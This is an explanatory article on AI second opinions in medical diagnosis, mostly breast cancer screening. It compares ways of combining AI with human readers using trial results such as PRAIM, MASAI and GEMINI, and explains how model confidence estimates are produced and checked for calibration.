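# AI second opinions in medical diagnosis: using model confidence to decide which cases people review

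## What an AI second opinion is and which errors it is meant to catch

An AI second opinion is a model's assessment of a medical case that a clinic or laboratory compares with a clinician's assessment. The case may be a scan, tissue slide, blood sample or patient record, and the comparison may happen before or after the clinician's decision is final. When the two assessments contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and someone can review the case while there is still time to change the treatment. Many of these models also estimate how likely their answer is to be correct. Hospitals can use that estimate to decide which cases a person should read first, twice or more closely.

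*Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues, 2022) describes a breast biopsy at Maccabi Healthcare Services, an Israeli health provider, that shows where such a check fits. A laboratory cuts the tissue into thin sections and stains them, a pathologist examines the slides and writes a report, and the treating doctors use that report to plan care. Here the pathologist reported that a 30-year-old patient had high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, meaning cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts, with a suspicion of very slight invasion. Software that re-reads all of Maccabi's breast biopsies then raised an alert for invasive cancer, which has broken out of the ducts. The pathologist re-examined the slides and amended the report to invasive cancer at several points, and special stains confirmed the change. The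 correction mattered a good deal for her treatment because the invasive areas also tested strongly positive for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target.

The alert corrected a diagnosis, but only following patients over time can show whether such corrections help them live longer or better.

### Four ways a diagnosis goes wrong

Radiologists make errors in an estimated 3–5% of the studies they report day to day (Brady, 2016, *Error and discrepancy in radiology*). In 60–80% of those errors, the radiologist misses an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. In most of the rest, the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges what it means. Brady also reproduces a finer breakdown by Kim and Mansfield, who classified 1,269 errors from case conferences at a US Army medical centre. Plain misses made up 42%. In another 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for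 more, and in 7% the abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a series.

A second reader is a person or model that examines a case another reader has also examined, and its most natural target is a finding that nobody saw. *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning* describes a stomach biopsy in which a few cancer cells were scattered under normal-looking surface tissue and were clear only at high magnification. The biopsy report missed them, but the later surgical specimen showed cancer, and an AI system marked the cells when it processed the original slide. Pathologists are more likely to miss findings like this when they are rushed or at the end of the day, and neither condition affects software.

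It is harder to estimate how many misses a second reader could realistically catch, because reviewers who know the outcome see more. Brady cites a review of older mammograms from women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the diagnosis found signs of cancer in 41% of the images, compared with 75% for reviewers who did. The same caution applies to interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a screen judged normal. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that 20–25% of these are visible on earlier mammograms, but that figure comes from reviews by people who knew about the cancer.

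A second reader can also catch a finding that the first reader saw but misjudged. In one prostate MRI case from *Diagnostic performance of a fully automated AI algorithm for lesion detection* (2025), radiologists gave a lesion a score of 2 on the five-point PI-RADS scale, which rates suspicion of significant cancer. The AI gave it a 4, and the biopsy found cancer of a grade that usually requires treatment. This works only if the second reader judges the images independently of the first. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a patient whose chest X-rays showed the same plainly visible round structure three times in a row, and all three reports passed over it. The first report was probably a simple misjudgement, but the later ones more likely followed the report before them.

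Sometimes a radiologist reads an image correctly but nobody acts on the finding. The report may not reach the referring doctor, or may be so badly worded that the doctor misses the point. Kim and Mansfield attributed 0.08% of errors to failed delivery, about one case in their collection, though such failures are unlikely to come up at the radiology conferences that supplied their cases. A second reading of the same image would not catch this error, because it would only confirm a correct finding. To catch it, someone has to check what was done after the report.

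The remaining error is the false alarm, in which a reader calls healthy or harmless tissue diseased. *Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* cites one review in which 1.3% of needle biopsies from outside hospitals had been wrongly diagnosed as malignant. A second reader can catch these errors only if the procedure also flags cases where the second reader finds less disease than the first. Maccabi's software is a safety net, a check that issues an alert only when it disagrees with the clinician in a way that matters. Both of its alerts require the model to detect something worse than the pathologist reported, so it cannot correct a false diagnosis of cancer. It also produces false alarms. 75% of its alerts led to no change in the diagnosis, often because the model had mistaken dead fat tissue or a benign growth for cancer.

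### Human second readers and their limits

Second reading is much older than AI. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) notes that most European countries have two readers examine each screening mammogram. If they disagree about recalling the woman for more tests, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a consensus meeting decides. In the United States, a single reader is the norm. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (as of July 2026) suggest double reading, based on evidence of moderate certainty. Based on evidence of very low certainty, they also suggest adding AI support to the two readers and advise against using a single reader with AI.

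*Screening mammography*, a Danish study, cites an estimate from earlier European guidelines that double reading raises sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, by 5–15%. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* summarises an analysis of the English programme, in which double reading with arbitration detected more cancers and recalled fewer women than single reading would have. But the cancers that only the second reader detected were smaller and of lower grade. Early detection helped some of these women, but others, whom the detection rate also counts as successes, may have been treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them.

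Pathologists mostly reserve second opinions for selected cases. According to *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading*, the American Society for Clinical Pathology recommends considering one for critical cases, problem-prone cases and cases that the treating clinician questions. The studies surveyed in that paper found major disagreement in 2–28% of reviewed surgical pathology cases, depending mainly on the organ. *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer* (2010) examined one hospital that routinely reviewed breast cancer slides from elsewhere and found that 10 of 93 reviews disagreed with the original report in a way that affected treatment.

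If cases get a second opinion only when the first reader has doubts, errors made with confidence are missed. In *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* (Evans, Kimani and colleagues, 2024), 16 British pathologists rated their confidence from 1 to 7 in each of more than 16,000 diagnoses. Errors were more common when confidence was low. Between a third and a half of the few diagnoses rated 1 to 3 contained a clinically important error, against just under 5% overall. But 514 of the 765 clinically important errors were in diagnoses given the highest rating, 7. Two of these were lymphomas that the pathologist had called a normal lymph node. Further stains or a specialist's opinion would probably have settled the diagnosis, but the pathologist saw no reason to ask for them. A check that runs on every case would also cover cases like these, where the first reader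 has no doubts.

Reviewing every case by hand takes a lot of specialists' time. Double reading doubles radiologists' workload, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), and *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* identifies time and workflow as the obstacles to routine second reads in pathology. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, rising to 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. In the Royal College of Pathologists' *Workforce data*, from a 2025 census, 60% of consultants reported working beyond their contracted hours in a typical week. These shortages explain much of the interest in AI readers, but nearly three-quarters of UK radiology departments that use AI to help interpret images told the Royal College of Radiologists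 that it had not affected their workload.

Two readers can also make the same mistake, and extra staff would not prevent that. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish screening cases in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced, which suggests that some of them were deferring. The study found no link between agreement and cancer detection, but it had no data on interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), and a cancer that both readers miss is likely to be one of these.

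An AI reader only partly avoids this problem. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) compared the breast cancers missed by the AI with those missed by human readers and found similar lesions, with masses accounting for about 40% of the AI's misses and 42% of the human ones. But the AI and the human readers can miss similar lesions in different patients. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) added an independent AI reading to ordinary double reading by two people. The AI found cancers that both people had missed, and the two people found four triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type, that the AI had missed.

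### Counting right and wrong answers

Three measures describe a reader's results, and a fourth, prevalence, describes the mix of cases. All four come from one table of counts. Before putting their software into use, Sandbank and colleagues tested it on 436 breast biopsies for which pathologists had agreed on the correct diagnosis. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Invasive cancer | No invasive cancer | Total |
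|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the case | 149 | 18 | 167 |
| AI did not flag it | 7 | 262 | 269 |
| Total | 156 | 280 | 436 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, here 149 of 156, or 95.5%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the reader does not flag, 262 of 280, or 93.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that actually have the disease, 149 of 167, or 89.2%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease, about 36% in this test because the researchers deliberately included many cancers.

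Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. In the Scottish screening data, readers found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. At that rate, 86 of 10,000 mammograms would show cancer. A model with the sensitivity and specificity above would flag about 82 of those, along with about 637 mammograms from healthy women, so its positive predictive value would drop to 11%.

This problem is worse for a safety net, which raises alerts only on cases that a clinician has already cleared or rated as less serious. If clinicians are competent, the prevalence of missed disease among these cases is low, so even an accurate model will raise many false alarms.

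### Risk and confidence

A model's risk score rates how likely a case is to show disease, while its confidence estimate rates how likely its answer is to be correct. A model can have high confidence that disease is present, high confidence that it is absent, or low confidence either way, and a risk score alone does not reliably distinguish these states.

Two mammograms from a Dutch study show an error that a model's uncertainty can catch and one that it can miss. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center worked out what would have happened to past screening examinations if radiologists had read only those the model was uncertain about. A 67-year-old woman with invasive cancer received a risk score of 40, too low for the model to recall her. But the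 model's uncertainty was high (0.86), so her images would have gone to two radiologists, who had in fact recalled her. A 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ received a risk score of 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so she would have been sent home without a radiologist reading her images.

Based on the risk score alone, both women would have been sent home. Using the confidence estimate would have prevented this for one woman but not the other, whose cancer was the only one found at screening that the scheme would have missed because of a confident AI reading. Verboom wants a separate estimate because neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a very high or very low risk score can look more certain than it is. The estimate itself needs testing for calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

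The two numbers support two kinds of prioritising. One is reading likely disease sooner. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026) describes pathology software that moves likely-positive or urgent cases to the top of the queue. This changes when a person reads a case, and a risk score is enough to do it. The other is reading doubtful cases more closely, with a second reader or extra tests. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes software that identifies ambiguous prostate biopsies and orders additional stains before the pathologist sees them. An obvious cancer should be read early but may not need this closer reading.

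Either way, a person usually has to decide what to do with the model's answer, and clinicians may follow wrong advice or dismiss right advice. The tendency to follow wrong advice is known as automation bias, and de Vries and colleagues cite research in which incorrect AI opinions swayed mammogram readers at every level of experience. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), some second readers dismissed the AI's advice when it had correctly flagged a cancer.

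## Choosing when the AI reads a case

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model still has to decide when clinicians see its answer and what happens if they disagree with it. These choices affect which errors the model can catch, which new ones it can cause, and whether it saves or adds staff work. There are five main arrangements. The model can mark the images while the first reader looks at them, or its answer can be hidden until that reader has decided. The model can count as an independent reader, with people settling any disagreement. Its output can determine whether one person or two should read a case. Or it can close low-risk cases without anyone reading them.

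Breast screening is a good place to compare these arrangements. Programmes with double reading already have a human second reader to measure the AI against, and a biopsy usually shows whether a suspicious finding was cancer. Cancers that every reader missed are much harder to identify, because finding them takes years of follow-up.

### Showing the AI's answer during the first reading

When the AI reads first, the radiologist opens a mammogram with suspicious areas already outlined, often with a score, and makes a single decision with the AI's opinion in view. The outlines can draw the radiologist's eye to an overlooked abnormality. They may also change the radiologist's mind about something already seen and dismissed.

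*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which this kind of support raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading time hardly changed, at 146 and 149 seconds. But these were test conditions, and the gain in practice could be quite different. A screening programme with a specificity of 77% would recall almost a quarter of healthy women, far more than real programmes do.

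The arrangement may not save time either. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, note that several studies of commercial chest X-ray software found that radiologists took longer to read images when they saw the AI's results, while others found that they saved only a few seconds. Radiologists have to look at each false mark before dismissing it.

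The main drawback of showing the AI's marks before the radiologist decides is that the radiologist no longer gives an independent opinion. A radiologist who sees no marks may search less carefully, and one who sees a false mark may recall a healthy woman for more tests. Nobody can tell afterwards what the radiologist would have decided alone, so the hospital cannot count the errors that the AI caught or caused.

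### Revealing the AI's answer after the clinician decides

A hospital can avoid this problem by having the radiologist read the images unaided and record a decision first. The software then raises an alert only if it rates the case as highly suspicious and the radiologist has called it normal. After an alert, the radiologist looks again and keeps or changes the decision. This can catch cancers the radiologist overlooked or misjudged. Like Maccabi's biopsy software, this method cannot correct a clinician's false alarms.

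Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested a safety net of this kind. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram. For each case, each radiologist chose either ordinary software or an AI-supported viewer from Vara, a Berlin company that employs some of the authors. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, and the other 201,079 women formed the control group.

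In the AI group, the model's score was high enough to trigger the safety net in 3,959 examinations, or 1.5%. The alert appeared in 2,233 of these, since it isn't needed when the radiologist has already marked the case as suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and changed their assessment. After a consensus conference, the German form of arbitration, 541 of these women came back for more tests, and 204 had breast cancer. Of these cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS).

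About one displayed alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a good yield for cases that a radiologist had just cleared. Eisemann and colleagues write that all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this is true only where the other radiologist had also cleared the case. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, though two to three years of follow-up should show whether those women developed cancer. Examinations with alerts took longer (a median of 99 seconds, against 30 for those on which the AI gave no opinion), but they made up fewer than 1% of cases.

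Vara's viewer also tags an examination as normal when the model is confident that it shows no cancer. This is part of a method called decision referral, which leaves uncertain cases to people. Unlike the alert, the tag is visible before the radiologist reads the images. Radiologists in the AI group still read all 154,891 tagged examinations, though quickly, and found 20 cancers. Control-group radiologists, who did not see the tag, found 25 cancers in 107,164 such examinations, a higher rate. The tag may have made radiologists less watchful, but the numbers are small, and the AI group did not recall a smaller share of the tagged women (1.2%, against 1.1% in the control group).

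Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, while recalls stayed about the same (38.3 per 1,000 without AI and 37.4 with it). More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Only some DCIS would become invasive if untreated, so the study cannot show how many of these women benefited from the diagnosis.

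These estimates also depend on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read all the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not zoom all four images together for part of the study, and its annotations did not display properly in consensus conferences if colleagues had used other software. The AI group therefore had a larger share of easy cases, with 59.4% of examinations tagged as normal, against 53.3% in the control group.

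The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who the two readers were and whether the AI had tagged the case as normal. Before this weighting, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 6.0 in the other group, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, against 38.4. The finding that AI support did not increase recalls therefore depends on the weighting. To check the method, the researchers analysed a placebo intervention, which should have no effect, and estimated a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the margin of error was about 10% either way, so they could have missed a moderate bias.

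A programme can also wait until the ordinary process is finished, then send cases where the AI still disagrees with the decision to someone else. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tried this in GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Double reading had found 106 cancers. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. After another review, 55 of them came back for tests and 11 had cancer. In four of those 11 cases, arbitrators had already considered a possible problem and dismissed it. Most of the extra reviews took less than 30 seconds, but the step increased the number of human readings by 6% and the number of recalls by 11.3%.

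*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes an earlier use of the same idea, which found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls. The AI flagged about 11% of cases for another look in the two pilot phases. For live use, the screening site chose a stricter setting that flagged 7.4%, to match the amount of review its staff could handle.

Outside screening, Topff and colleagues ran a similar check on 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already reported. One algorithm looked for abnormalities in the images and another extracted the findings from the written reports. The software flagged 5,289 X-rays (21.1%) in which it detected a potentially important finding that the report did not mention. A radiologist working for the software company narrowed these to 47, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of them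 as clinically relevant misses. These were 25 lung nodules or masses, six small collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. One of the nodules was a metastasis in a 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer, whose X-ray had been reported as normal.

Only one flag in 151 was useful, but the first review took less than five hours, or under nine minutes for each confirmed miss. The reviewer averaged about three seconds per case because most flags were obviously wrong. Some reports were flagged only because they used a general phrase such as "known extensive disease" instead of listing each finding. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 cases that the first reviewer dismissed, so the true number of misses may be higher. The study was also retrospective, and a hospital would need to run the check within hours to help a patient with a collapsed lung.

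### Counting the AI as an independent reader

An AI can also read every case independently, and its opinion can count as much as a radiologist's. If any reader flags a case, it goes to arbitration. The AI can join two radiologists as a third reader or replace one of them. Either way, it can catch cancers that people overlook or misjudge, if the arbitrators accept its opinion. It also sends more images from healthy women to arbitration. If it replaces a radiologist, the programme misses the cancers that only that radiologist would have found.

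ScreenTrustCAD was an early prospective test of this arrangement. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe how two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, without seeing one another's opinions. Two radiologists then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged, with the AI's score and marks in view. Because all flagged cases went forward, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

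| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | Two radiologists and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 6,002 | 3,162 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 1,716 | 861 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 269 | 246 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI increased flagged cases by 21%, but recalls fell by 4% because the discussions filtered out most of the AI's false alarms. For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Even if a discussion took five times as long as a reading, the change would save a lot of time.

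The radiologists may also have dismissed some real cancers in these discussions. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that when only the AI had flagged a case, the radiologists leaned towards dismissing it because they knew that two colleagues had found nothing. In a programme where the AI replaced one radiologist, only one colleague would have found nothing, and the discussion might go differently. Some evidence suggests that the AI's flags deserved more trust. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports on a later analysis of nearly 55,000 women screened with the same software, in which the positive predictive value was 85% higher for recalls initiated by the AI than for those initiated by one radiologist.

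Arbitration worked less well as a filter in Germany than in Stockholm. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that adding an AI to two radiologists raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115 among 15,356 women. Arbitration cases rose by 61% and recalls by 22%. In Stockholm, adding AI as a third reader had increased arbitration by 46% but recalls by only 5%. All nine invasive cancers that only the German AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly, so they may have been less urgent than average. If the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists, the programme would have found about 110 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, though the difference could be due to chance.

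A more cautious way to replace the second reader is to count the AI's opinion as the second reading only when the AI and the first radiologist agree that no recall is needed. A second radiologist reads all other cases. De Vries and colleagues simulated this with the GEMINI data and found that it would have cut human readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2% without missing any of the cancers that double reading had found.

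The time saved can go toward the extra check after the final decision. With both steps, GEMINI's main scenario detected 10.4% more cancers, with about the same number of recalls and up to 31% fewer human readings. The saving drops to 19% if three people review each disagreement. These figures assume that radiologists would read just as carefully if they knew that an AI was often the only other reader. They also exclude the roughly one in ten examinations that fell outside the AI software's approved use, which would still need two radiologists.

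### Using the AI to decide whether one person or two should read

When two radiologists read every mammogram, the second spends most of their time on healthy women. An AI can score each mammogram first, so that the second radiologist reads only those with a high risk score. The second radiologist can then catch the first one's errors only in those cases. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and they may find the score reassuring.

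The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this arrangement using software called Transpara, which gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, one radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks.

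*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which here included those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

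The trial did not show that AI-supported screening leads to fewer interval cancers, even though the rate was 12% lower with it. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less reading. The researchers wanted to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading.

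The ratio of interval cancer rates between the AI and control groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. Since 18% is below the 20% limit, the trial established non-inferiority, but it did not show a reduction, which would have required the whole interval to lie below 1. The counts were small, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

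The headline claim in Lund University's announcement is nevertheless "fewer missed cancer cases". An expert panel more carefully describes the reduction as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These counts are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive, and they come from the same small set of cases.

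The trial did find a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no change in specificity. Sensitivity could clearly improve without a clear fall in interval cancers because the researchers calculated it as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. Even if the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 per 1,000 in both groups, sensitivity in the AI group would have been about 78%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

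Those extra cancers, 1.4 per 1,000 women, far outnumber the 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 that the AI may have prevented. Some would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm, and it will take further screening rounds to learn how many of these were that slow.

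The saving in labour is much clearer, with radiologists doing 44% less reading in the AI group. Recalls rose little, if at all. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Lund University says many Swedish regions have started introducing AI-supported screening. The European Commission's guidelines still advise against using a single reader with AI, as was done for most women in the AI group.

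### Letting the AI close low-risk cases

In the last arrangement, the AI reads every examination first and issues a final normal result for those below a certain score, and radiologists read only the rest. This saves the most time, and it prevents false alarms in the cases the AI closes because no radiologist sees them. But if the AI gives a cancer a low score, nobody can correct the error until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screen.

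A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested this in Córdoba, Spain, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, as Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports. The trial included 31,301 women, and each woman's images went through two separate processes. In one, two radiologists read them without AI. In the other, Transpara scored them from 1 to 10, closed those with scores of 1–7 and passed the rest to two radiologists, who could see its results. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* sets out the findings:

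| | Double reading without AI | AI closes low-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that people read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Individual readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI process needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15% more cancers. But it failed on recalls, which rose by almost 15% in relative terms, when the researchers had allowed at most 5%. Local practice may explain part of the increase. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the same programme, Córdoba has no arbitration and recalls a woman if either radiologist wants to. In Stockholm, arbitration stopped the AI's false alarms from becoming recalls.

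The AI process found 54 cancers that double reading missed, but it missed 24 that double reading found. Radiologists had reviewed 13 of those 24 with the AI's help and cleared them. The AI had closed the other 11 as low-risk, so no radiologist in that process saw them. Most were subtle, and nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays taken from several angles into a layered picture of the breast.

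The extra cancers can only have come from the examinations that people read with the AI's help. Closing low-risk examinations without a person reading them saved time, but it missed one known cancer for about every 1,800 examinations closed. A programme with enough radiologists to keep reading those examinations could find the extra cancers without these misses, while one that is short of radiologists might decide that their time is better spent elsewhere.

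The PRAIM data suggest a lower rate of missed cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that Vara's software tagged as normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when people read everything. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in tagged examinations, or about one per 7,700 tagged examinations. The two programmes used different software and cut-offs, so this does not mean that one model is safer than the other.

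Neither figure includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. In a trial like Córdoba's, later follow-up cannot fully settle which process is better, because a woman with a suspicious result from either one gets further tests. No group of women is screened using only the AI's decisions, so interval cancers cannot be compared between the two processes. A randomised trial like MASAI could make that comparison, but MASAI kept at least one human reader for everyone.

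If the AI had been the only initial reader in the Stockholm data, radiologists would have discussed only the cases it flagged. They would have found 246 cancers instead of 250 and recalled 47% fewer women. Dembrower and colleagues point out that doctors would then never see most mammograms, which raises questions about who is responsible for a missed cancer, whether the public would accept this arrangement and how new radiologists would learn.

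### How the patient's risk affects the choice

Disease is much more common in clinics that see patients with symptoms or known risk factors than in screening programmes, so an arrangement that suits screening may not suit those clinics. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) studies this difference with a mathematical model of two pathways. When the AI is a gatekeeper, it assesses patients first and decides who needs to see a specialist. When it is a second opinion, the specialist examines the patient and then consults the AI.

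The order matters in their model because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. A specialist who sees the AI's result first may stay too close to it, and one who has already made a diagnosis may discount the AI's. How easily the second opinion overturns the first also depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. If a patient is at high risk and the specialist finds nothing, the specialist will tend to accept a positive result from the AI because it is plausible. This catches some cases the specialist missed, but it also leads to unnecessary treatment when the specialist was right.

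Dai and Singh conclude that AI is generally better used as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk patients, for whom a missed diagnosis does the most damage. In their model, it is best to use no AI at all for some patients in between, because anchoring can distort the final decision so much that the extra information is not worth having. This is surprising, since extra information should help most when the diagnosis is most uncertain.

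The model was also applied to records of glaucoma patients. When specialists often missed the disease and a missed diagnosis was very costly, a highly sensitive AI used as a second opinion cut the expected cost of errors by 38–68% compared with no AI. When a missed diagnosis and an unnecessary treatment were equally costly, using the AI as a gatekeeper did better, reducing the expected cost by 25–45%. If specialists were already good at detecting glaucoma, using AI for every patient could worsen results.

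These calculations assume that clinicians anchor as the model describes, and no clinic has tested the pathways. The screening results at least agree with them, since MASAI and the Córdoba trial both let an AI sort a low-risk population. The case against AI for intermediate-risk patients is less certain, because it might not hold if a separate arbitrator saw both opinions at the same time, with neither coming first.

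The table below matches each arrangement to the purpose it suits best.

| Purpose | Arrangement | Effect on human time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a single reader notice more | Show the AI's answer during the first reading | Little change, sometimes longer | The reader follows false marks or searches less carefully when there are none |
| Catch serious misses without influencing the first decision | Reveal the AI's answer after the clinician decides | A small increase | More recalls, and no check on the clinician's false alarms |
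| Replace a second reader who is hard to find | Count the AI as an independent reader, with arbitration | Half as many initial readings, but more arbitration | Loss of the cancers that only the replaced reader would have found |
| Concentrate double reading on likely cancers | Let the AI decide whether one person or two read | 44% less reading in MASAI | A cancer with a low score gets only one reader |
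| Save as much reading as possible in a low-risk population | Let the AI close low-risk cases | 64% less reading in Córdoba | Nobody sees a cancer with a low score |

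## Producing a confidence estimate and testing it

A hospital that lets an AI close cases, or decide which ones get a second reader, needs to know how often the model is wrong when its confidence is high. Developers can produce a confidence estimate in several ways, all of which can give badly wrong estimates. Testing an estimate requires comparing it with the correct diagnoses for a set of cases, preferably from the hospital that will use the software.

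### Where the number comes from

The simplest estimate is the probability that a classifier already produces. An image classifier computes a score for each possible diagnosis, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The highest probability is its confidence in its answer. A model that answers in words can supply a similar number. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) calculates it from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the confidence in "yes" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

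Such numbers can be useful. The medical image model in *MedJev* (2026) was right on 62.33% of its test cases overall, but on 92.67% of the 14.4% where its confidence was highest. The weakness is that the probabilities add up to 100% even if the correct diagnosis isn't on the list. Vanderbilt Health gives the example of a network that has learned only African mammals. It may label a picture of a South American jaguar as a leopard with high confidence, because it has no option for "unknown".

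Another approach estimates confidence from how much several answers to the same case differ. A developer can get these answers by training several networks from different random starting points, or by running one network many times while randomly switching off parts of it (Monte Carlo dropout). With a model that writes its answers, the developer can ask the same question 20 times. If 17 answers are "pneumonia", the confidence is 85%.

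But answers can agree and still be wrong, especially if they all come from the same training data. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) used the 20-answer method on eight vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. All eight were overconfident. The most accurate averaged 95.4% confidence but was right 65.1% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated than smaller ones.

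Software can also measure how far a new image is from the training data. A network turns each image into a long list of numbers, and more similar images should get more similar lists. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, so some methods constrain the network to keep the lists for unlike images apart. One is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), whose last layer gives higher uncertainty the further an image is from the training images. This can reveal a slide from the wrong organ or an unfamiliar stain, but it helps less with a borderline tumour that resembles many training images and is still hard to classify.

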